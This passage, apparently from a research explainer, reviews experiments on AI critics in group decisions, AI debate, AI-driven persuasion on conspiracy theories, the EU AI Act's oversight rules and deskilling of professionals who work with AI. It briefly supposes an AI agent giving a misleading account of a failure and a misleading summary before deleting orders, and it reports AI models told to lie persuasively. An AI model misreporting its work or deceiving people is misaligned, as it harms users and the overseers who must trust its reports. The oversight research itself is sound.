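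A shortage of facts doesn't fully explain these results. If groups had added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI and 60% of those without a facilitator would have picked the best city. Instead, their choices depended more on the facts about the city they had preferred from the start. Someone arguing for the neglected city might have helped, which could be one reason Córdova and colleagues' system did better. However, the two experiments also differed in model, group size and task, so the comparison doesn't show that dissent made the difference.

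### One junior and three seniors

In 2025, Lee and colleagues tested whether an AI could help a dissenter with less power than the rest of the group. They put 48 Korean participants into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group spent 20 minutes choosing an employee to promote and another 20 choosing a contractor. The instructions steered seniors toward a safe option and juniors toward a bold one. Juniors believed the seniors would decide whether they got extra pay, though everyone received the same amount.

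Each group had an AI critic for one of its two tasks. With the AI, juniors' satisfaction with the decision process rose from 3.92 to 4.68 out of 7, and their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Seniors were also more satisfied. Mental workload and psychological safety (how safe people felt speaking up) did not change significantly. One junior was relieved that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". One senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

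In their 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues also tested a version that let the junior write to the AI privately. The AI reworded these messages and posted them as its own opinion, mixed with objections it had come up with itself. The seniors didn't know it could do this. The table shows the juniors' average results.

| Measure | No AI | AI objections only | AI objections and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
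| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The two papers seem to report data from the same 12 groups, because juniors' psychological safety with AI objections has the same average (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both. The middle column is therefore probably not a replication of the earlier result, and each AI column covers only 12 juniors.

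The private channel made juniors feel less safe, though the researchers had expected it to make them feel safer. Seniors often dismissed what the AI posted. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Juniors who had used the channel then saw the group ignore their opinions, and they couldn't defend those opinions without giving themselves away. They also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on. When the AI posted only its own objections, juniors had less at stake if the seniors ignored those objections.

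Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude that anonymity can protect dissenters but take away their sense of owning their contribution. They argue that AI should prompt groups to reflect, while organizations should remain responsible for making disagreement safe.

Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time across all conditions, and Lee and Lee report that neither version of the AI changed this. A modest change would have been hard to detect with so few groups. Neither task had a correct answer, so siding with the seniors wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the experiment can't show whether the AI improved anyone's judgment.

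The results give little support to the fear that juniors would let the AI speak for them, and they don't clearly show that feeling less isolated led juniors to argue more. Juniors sent about as many messages with the AI as without it. Those with the private channel typed more, although that increase could be due to chance.

The evidence therefore favors the hopeful view about how a dissenter feels, but the skeptical view about how much the dissent matters. Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an AI critic has helped. People can be happier with a decision simply because they heard an objection, even if they ignored it, and Chiang and colleagues found that the most accurate groups were the least pleased with their performance.

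An AI's objections may influence people more when they challenge another AI than when they challenge colleagues. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the objections improved accuracy only when they challenged RiskComp. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested individuals advised by several AIs and found that a single dissenting AI made them more willing to reconsider. Contradicting a machine doesn't threaten anyone's standing in the group, but the seniors had their own positions to defend.

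None of these experiments compared the AI with a human dissenter making the same objections, so we can't tell how much a group would lose by replacing a critical colleague with an AI critic. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a second human junior in future research. Several of their participants said they might have paid more attention to the AI's messages if they had believed a person wrote them.

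### When the AI is gone

An AI critic might teach a group to look for objections, or the group might come to rely on the AI to find them. Córdova and colleagues warn that groups used to this kind of help could become less able to organize themselves. Individuals can do worse after losing a different kind of AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people whose AI assistance had just ended solved 76% of reading problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had it.

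No experiment with an AI dissenter was designed to test the group afterwards without it. Lee and colleagues' design comes closest, because they varied the order of the conditions, so some groups did the task without AI right after the one with it. But they didn't analyze the two orders separately, and an effect that carried over for a few minutes would be weak evidence about lasting habits.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied groups talking without an AI after their members had used one. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Beforehand, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

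The groups whose members had used the chatbot then had better discussions than the video groups, by 0.31 standard deviations, and the writing groups, by 0.27. The improvement came mainly from groups with members on both sides of the issue. They seemed to justify their opinions more fully, show more respect for counterarguments and try harder to find common ground.

The chatbot asked questions instead of objecting, and the discussion followed almost immediately, so the study doesn't test what a group learns from an AI dissenter. The scores measure how people argued, not whether they were right. The same AI model that ran the chatbot produced the scores, although the researchers checked them against another model and human ratings.

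The chatbot also affected when people changed their minds. Those who had used it did so after talking to the AI, while the others did so after talking to each other. An AI that improves a group's discussion may therefore still do some of the persuading that members would otherwise have done.

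## Testing one's own view against AI-written counterarguments

A person with no group to talk to can still ask an AI to argue against an opinion before acting on it. This builds on an older method that needs no AI, which is to consider the opposite of what one believes. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this method in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

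Lord and his co-authors argue that bias often comes from failing to think of other possibilities, and that resolving to be fair doesn't bring any to mind. Someone who reads a study supporting the death penalty may sincerely believe they are judging it fairly, but they learn more by asking whether the same methods would have convinced them if the study had found the opposite.

The method also works on experts. People's estimates tend to drift toward any number they have just heard, which psychologists call an anchor. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts' estimates drifted less after they listed arguments against the anchor.

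But people can list only the objections they can think of. The programmer whose shop kept overselling could have spent an hour considering the opposite without realizing that two servers can sell the same last item between refreshes. An AI can supply objections like this one. The user still chooses when to ask, how to frame the question and when to stop, however. People are also least likely to ask about the opinions they feel surest of.

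### What an AI adds to written instructions

In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) tested whether receiving objections from an AI does more than being told to imagine them. They had 45 design students draft ideas for a website where residents report potholes and similar problems to their city. Before revising, one group only reviewed their drafts. A second group followed written instructions for imagining the objections of people the website would affect. A third received two rounds of four objections from GPT-4.1, which followed similar instructions.

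| Before revising | Ideas edited | Ideas added | How much students reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed their own draft | 0.53 | 2.13 | 4.00 |
| Followed written instructions | 1.60 | 0.80 | 5.47 |
| Received objections from an AI | 1.93 | 1.27 | 5.47 |

Students given written instructions edited almost as much as those given the AI, and the small difference could be due to chance. The AI's objections were more specific, which may be why students in that group rewrote six ideas, compared with one in the instructions group and none among those who only reviewed their drafts. One student had planned to merge duplicate reports automatically. The AI objected that residents might feel their efforts didn't count, so the student decided to add each resident's name to the existing report instead.

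The students could also tell the AI what to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 did so to protect some of their ideas from further criticism, including plans to use a chatbot. A critic that takes instructions from the person it criticizes may never examine that person's favorite assumptions.

Han and Martelaro counted changes to the students' proposals but didn't test whether the students could find objections to their next design without help, so this experiment doesn't show that they learned to argue. Some students felt more confident because the AI had "tested" their ideas. The researchers warn that invented objections are no substitute for asking real residents.

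### Reading the case for both answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI-written arguments make people more accurate. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four hard questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could consult an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. It had picked the right answer to three of each person's four questions.

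Participants first chose an answer on their own and said how likely it was to be right. Half of them then read two arguments written by an AI, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely and gave a final probability.

The researchers measured how far people moved toward the model's answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability a person gives that answer. Each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. People who hadn't read the arguments moved 1.60 units on average, enough to take someone from 50% to 83%, while those who had read them moved 1.07 units, enough to take someone from 50% to 74%.

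The readers were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Across all questions, 73% of the readers' final answers were right, compared with 69% for the others. The readers' accuracy didn't improve significantly more than the others' did, and neither group beat the model's 75%.

The readers' Brier scores were also worse (0.376 against 0.329). In its simplest form, this score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who hadn't read the arguments usually deferred to the model with confidence, which works well when the model is right three times out of four. The readers' extra doubt might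 have helped them if the model had been wrong more often.

If the arguments had taught people to tell good reasons from bad ones, their trust in the model should have fallen mainly where it was wrong. The researchers tested for this pattern and didn't find it to a significant degree, so the arguments seem to have made people more doubtful of the model in general.

Some participants did show skill in questioning the model. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model had first picked the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what they learned by questioning it, or both. But catching contradictions won't work when a model is wrong but consistent.

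### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

People in the first experiment couldn't look anything up. In the second, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final one. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

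Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers offered later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the effect. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. For example, a wrong legal opinion may quote the right statute and define its terms correctly, so someone who checks those details will find no errors.

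GPT-4's list of suggested questions didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Experts considered only about 40% of the suggested questions useful. Ten other people who did the same research task without any AI were also right 73% of the time. Two of them, with 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that people do better without AI, but their results leave it unclear what GPT-4's answers contributed.

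### One adviser or a debate between two

Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023 in both of their experiments. Researchers have since used newer models to test AI debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is right half the time.

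In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease using GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335.

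The single adviser sometimes argued against the person's first answer, much as an AI does when someone asks it to attack their opinion. When the person had been wrong, they switched to the right answer 74.7% of the time. When they had been right, they gave up the right answer 50.7% of the time. The adviser was therefore more persuasive when it was right, but people had started with more right answers than wrong ones, so they had more to lose. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, the share that are right afterwards is

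a × (1 − 0.507) + (1 − a) × 0.747

People's accuracy in these conversations fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. On these figures, hearing only the opposing case helps people who are right less than about 60% of the time and harms people who are right more often. The threshold would differ with another model or subject. People who have asked for the opposing case may also discount it more, because they know why the AI is making it.

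One-sided arguments for an AI's own answer have a similar problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations of an AI's predictions seemed to make people rely more on those predictions but didn't improve people's accuracy or calibration.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their experiments had 507 participants and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about each development. Someone who wrongly thinks supersonic airliners never flew, for example, will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them.

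Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people with a single adviser. This is encouraging, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so making people doubt their wrong beliefs enough to guess would have produced about half of the gain. Judging from the percentages, the two groups had roughly 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the reason their final scores differed.

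After reading a debate, people who were more confident in their judgment of the claim debated were more often right. Overall, 61.3% of readers judged the claim correctly, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

Neither study tested whether people could judge arguments better without the AI afterwards. Carro and colleagues came closest by having some participants read a debate about one claim and then judge another claim on the same topic. Those participants were right 58.4% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing. Even a clear improvement could have come from learning about the topic, supersonic aircraft, rather than learning how to argue.

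### Persuasion works in both directions

The best-known research on changing people's minds with AI concerns conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked believers to describe a theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

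Science, which published the study, later warned readers about problems with its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The drop in belief is still about 20%.

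Other experiments support the result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced it twice (Retraction Watch, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Members of the original team have found similar effects on other beliefs, including antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging.

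Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Talking to an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong did, so the AI's arguments themselves had an effect.

These people ended up with more accurate beliefs, but they may not have become better at judging evidence. Researchers can test this by having the AI argue for the false side. People who can judge evidence should resist a bad case more than a good one, whereas people who are simply open to persuasion will follow either.

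Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told an AI to argue for or against that theory and allowed it to lie. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for it. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model with its normal safeguards, lowered belief by 17.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 23.2 points when arguing for it.

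This looks much more like persuasion than learning to weigh evidence. In the 2024 study, people also came to doubt theories they hadn't discussed with the AI. That spread to other beliefs isn't evidence that they had become better at spotting bad arguments, because in 2026, hearing an AI argue for one theory also made people believe others more.

Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Telling the AI to use only accurate claims cut the average rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the average fall stayed at 11.0. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief even when the researchers told it to do the opposite.

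Even so, true statements could mislead people. In the conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, its arguments for the conspiracy theory still raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Someone who checks every claim in an AI's counterargument could find them all true and still reach the wrong conclusion because of what the AI left out.

### Taking one view through the steps

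These experiments suggest a procedure for testing an opinion with an AI, although some steps have much better support than others. Suppose the shop's programmer plans to refresh the stock counts every five seconds instead of every minute.

The programmer **writes down the view and a probability**: "A five-second refresh will prevent most of the overselling (80%)." This makes the original opinion harder to misremember later and gives the programmer something to score. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' experiments did this, so their results can't show whether it helps.

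The programmer asks the AI for the strongest case that a five-second refresh would solve the problem and the strongest case that it wouldn't, using only claims the AI is confident are true. This step has the best experimental support. People in the debate experiments judged claims more accurately after hearing both sides, whereas many people who heard only the opposing case gave up correct answers.

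**The programmer doesn't reveal which side is theirs.** They word the request as a neutral question and don't mention having a plan. The support for this step is indirect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tests, every model gave more arguments for the option the user was leaning toward. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments didn't know what the judges believed, but the researchers didn't compare them with debaters who did. Telling the AI to attack the plan would also reveal the programmer's side, and in Batista and Griffiths' number game, random evidence worked better than deliberate contradiction.

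The AI argues for the faster refresh on the grounds that most customers who buy a sold-out item probably arrive well after the last one has gone, so a more current count would stop them. Its argument against is that two servers can sell the last item within the same second during a busy sale. The arguments differ on how soon the extra orders arrive after the last item sells, which the programmer can look up.

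**The facts can be checked somewhere else.** The shop's records show 40 oversold orders last month, 35 of which came within a second of the last item's sale. A refresh every five seconds has only a one-in-five chance of falling within any given second, so it would have prevented about 7 of those 35. Even if it had also prevented the other five, the total would be only about 12 of the 40.

The evidence on whether checking helps is mixed. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was wrong, and that verification tools could make them more skeptical. But the freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues became surer of wrong answers when they did their own research. Looking up the fact the two cases disagree on should be safer than looking for support for one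 of them, but this is a reasonable guess, not an experimental result.

The programmer then revises the probability, which started at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the programmer judges that records like these are 20 times as likely if the plan will fail as if it will work, the odds become 4 to 20, and the new probability is about 17%. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, calibration improved when people revised their answers after a debate. But calibration was worse among the people who read both arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, so the benefit isn't certain.

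**Showing the result to a person who disagrees.** The programmer takes the records and the new estimate to a colleague who still thinks a faster refresh would be enough. The colleague points out that the warehouse also sells items by phone and enters those sales only at the end of the day. Neither a faster refresh nor a single database would prevent the overselling this delay causes. The AI couldn't have known about the phone sales, and the programmer hadn't thought to mention them.

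The main support for this step comes from the group experiments described earlier, in which people with different information and opinions corrected each other. Carro and colleagues found no further gain when participants discussed an AI debate in small groups (63.0% were right before and 62.2% after). But these participants had all read the same debate about an unfamiliar subject, so unlike the colleague, who knows the shop, they may have had little to tell each other.

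People may be more careful about a claim when they expect others to see it. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had people write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to the AI. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, belief rose by 23 points out of 100, but the share of people who said they would publicly post supporting it rose by only about 9 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Conversations in which the AI models argued against the theories had a much larger effect on what people would post. The researchers suggest that people are more cautious about sharing claims that might be false, partly because sharing them can damage their reputation. Talking privately with an AI doesn't carry that risk.

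## Keeping people able to oversee AI systems

A colleague who remembers the phone sales can correct one plan at one shop. Organizations that rely heavily on AI need people whose job is to make such corrections. This oversight workforce rates AI systems' answers, reviews the code and research they produce, approves their actions and investigates their failures.

### Four jobs that depend on doubting a fluent answer

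Suppose the shop now lets an AI agent maintain its software. During the agent's training, a rater compared two of its answers about overselling. One recommended a faster refresh in confident, tidy prose, and the other hesitantly suggested a single database. If the rater preferred the first, training made the agent more likely to give answers like it.

At the shop, a code reviewer gets the agent's faster refresh with a note that every test passed. The tests run on one server, so they can't detect two servers selling the same item. The reviewer has to notice this and then delay a release the rest of the team wants.

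The agent also asks a manager for permission to delete 300 "duplicate" orders. Its summary looks reasonable, but some customers really did order twice, and the manager will find this out only by opening some of the orders.

When the shop oversells again and the agent blames a slow network, whoever investigates has to know the system well enough to doubt that explanation. *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

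In each job, the person also has to speak up after noticing the error. People with little power in a group often don't, and the seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiments found it easy to ignore an objection they didn't like.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this oversight compulsory for "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. The requirement would probably not cover the shop's code reviewer.

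Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behavior
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override what it produces
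- stop the system safely.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing people's faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, amendments adopted that summer delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

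The same amendments weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to support staff in learning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty didn't suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

Knowing about automation bias may not protect people from it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, describe clinicians who unconditionally trusted a system's predictions about patients, including some that the researchers knew were wrong. The second example is an anecdote from the researchers' own work, but the clinicians were making decisions in their own field.

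*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a provider can warn a loan officer about automation bias, but the bank decides how much time the officer has for each application. Article 26 does require organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither it nor the Act's rules for providers require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseers catch, or whether they keep their skill over time.

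### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The most direct measurements of whether professionals lose a skill after working with AI come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

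*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

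The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the AI to direct their attention. Different patients or more hurried doctors could also have lowered the detection rate. Poland had suspended its screening program, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors had spent looking.

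Another of their figures adds to this doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced, even though AI had raised detection by an average of 8.1 points in earlier randomized trials. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided skill may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

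A later trial didn't find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

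| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors' detection rate appeared to rise, but mostly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase. The gain almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, so it isn't clear that these doctors learned from the AI either.

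The trial can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Counting only larger polyps could also hide a decline in finding small ones. A loss of two or three points would be compatible with both the Polish and Norwegian results, so the results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection (2025)* reports on a center that installed AI in half of its examination rooms and analyzed data from 4,712 patients over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seem to have kept improving.

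None of these studies suggests that patients would be better off without the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI increased adenoma detection whatever the doctor's skill. A doctor's unaided skill still matters when the equipment is unavailable or the AI misses something.

### Programmers and Go players

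Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects people who are still learning a skill, unlike the doctors, who already had the skill they stood to lose. They had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The largest gap was on debugging questions, the part closest to an overseer's job. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster.

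In the AI group, people who asked the assistant for explanations or put conceptual questions to it tended to score well on the quiz, while those who had it write the code tended to score badly. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after a single session, so it didn't measure how much either group would have known a month later.

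Professional Go players provide the best evidence that AI can improve human judgment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning. After AI surpassed the best humans in 2016, players made better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had played before.

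An AI graded the players, so those who copied its style would have scored better for that reason alone. But they couldn't consult a program during a game, so they must have learned something they could use unaided. They also studied in unusually good conditions, because a player can choose a move, see how a program rates it and then try the idea on an opponent who will punish a mistake.

These studies measured what happens when people practice differently, but none of them removed anyone's human critics. The endoscopists lost some practice at searching the screen unaided, and Shen and Tamkin's comparison group worked alone, without colleagues to object to their code. The Go players kept their opponents and gained an AI. Go is therefore an encouraging example of adding an assistant to an adversarial community, but it provides little evidence about replacing that community with an assistant.

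The studies give a reason to take the claim seriously. They show that AI can leave people less able to find errors unaided, at least when they are learning, though this isn't inevitable. To separate the effect of using AI from the effect of losing colleagues' criticism, researchers could divide junior staff into four groups that get an AI assistant, regular criticism from colleagues, both, or neither, and then test everyone without help.

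Little other evidence fills the gap. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) searched for research on harm and found 584 empirical papers. Only 21 concerned AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. The search ended in August 2025, so it missed the newest experiments.

### Where the next reviewers come from

If displacement does weaken oversight, it may do so mainly by changing how people who aren't yet experts learn. A junior programmer submits code, and a senior one explains what is wrong with it. Later the junior starts commenting on other people's code, and learns from their replies which objections hold up and how to make them to someone more powerful. A junior who takes every question to an assistant, and has it draft the review comments too, could become a senior without much experience of receiving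 or giving criticism.

A shortage of reviewers would take years to appear. Suppose a company has ten reviewers, who each train for ten years and then work for twenty. One retires every two years and a junior takes their place. If the company stopped taking on juniors today, the ones already in training would fill every vacancy for the next decade. After that, the number of reviewers would start to fall, and training replacements would take another ten years.

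The evidence for this route is mostly indirect. Marai and colleagues argue that using AI in place of peers reduces practice in constructive disagreement, but they base this on observation from research and teaching and give no data. The mentor who sent a junior engineer to ChatGPT is one case, and the finding that feedback dropped more among less experienced programmers rests on data from 14 people. But the senior engineer at Anthropic who missed juniors' questions also thought the juniors were learning faster.

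Employers may also be hiring fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records to study employment since late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. There was no similar fall among more experienced workers in the same occupations.

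Having fewer juniors would shrink the supply of future reviewers, even if those who remained got as much criticism as before. This is a different problem from displacement and needs a different solution. A company with fewer juniors could give each of them more attention, or it could give them an AI subscription and leave them to work alone.

### What might keep reviewers sharp

The easiest remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than showing people the AI's explanations did, but people liked them least. Sánchez recommends a similar habit for doctors, as a proposal rather than a finding about patients.

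The organization can also score written first judgments. If a reviewer writes "80% likely to be safe" on a hundred changes and thirty of them fail, the reviewer is overconfident, and a record of the final decisions alone might not show it.

Regular work without AI should preserve skills that people would otherwise stop using, but it isn't clear how much is enough. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If the fall in their detection rate was a real loss of skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. There was also plenty of unaided work at the center with AI in half of its rooms, and there was no decline there. Unaided sessions are still worth having, because an organization can't tell whether a skill is fading if nobody uses it without AI.

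Organizations can also plant errors in the work that reviewers check. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. People often miss what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As AI systems make fewer errors, their reviewers will face the same problem, and planted errors would give them more to find.

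Planted errors can measure skill too, as in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which one of 79 peer reviews identified a deliberate flaw. Ten aren't enough, because a reviewer who catches only 60% of errors has about a one-in-six chance of catching at least eight of them and looking like someone who catches 80%. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones, or reviewers will get good at finding planted errors rather than real ones.

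Rogelberg reports that Fiona Fung, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code team, said on a podcast that the work had started to feel lonely because everyone was busy with their own agents. To bring people back together, the company introduced hackathons and lunches at which employees program in pairs. Fung considers both successful and says she learns something whenever she watches a colleague work.

That is one manager's opinion, and she was trying to solve loneliness. An Anthropic spokesperson said that people used to pair up to work through a hard problem together, and now increasingly do it to see how a colleague uses the tools. People can learn a lot that way without having their conclusions challenged. Pairing might do more for oversight if one person had to defend the agent's work while the other looked for flaws in it. The students reasoned better alone after working in teams, which suggests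 that such practice could also help people reason alone, although the students' partners were cooperating.

The last remedy concerns groups of reviewers, who may all miss the same error if they consult the same assistant. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss an error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, the formula for shared errors given earlier puts the figure at 12%, three times as high. Article 14 calls for two people to verify biometric matches separately, but it doesn't specify whether they may rely on the same software.

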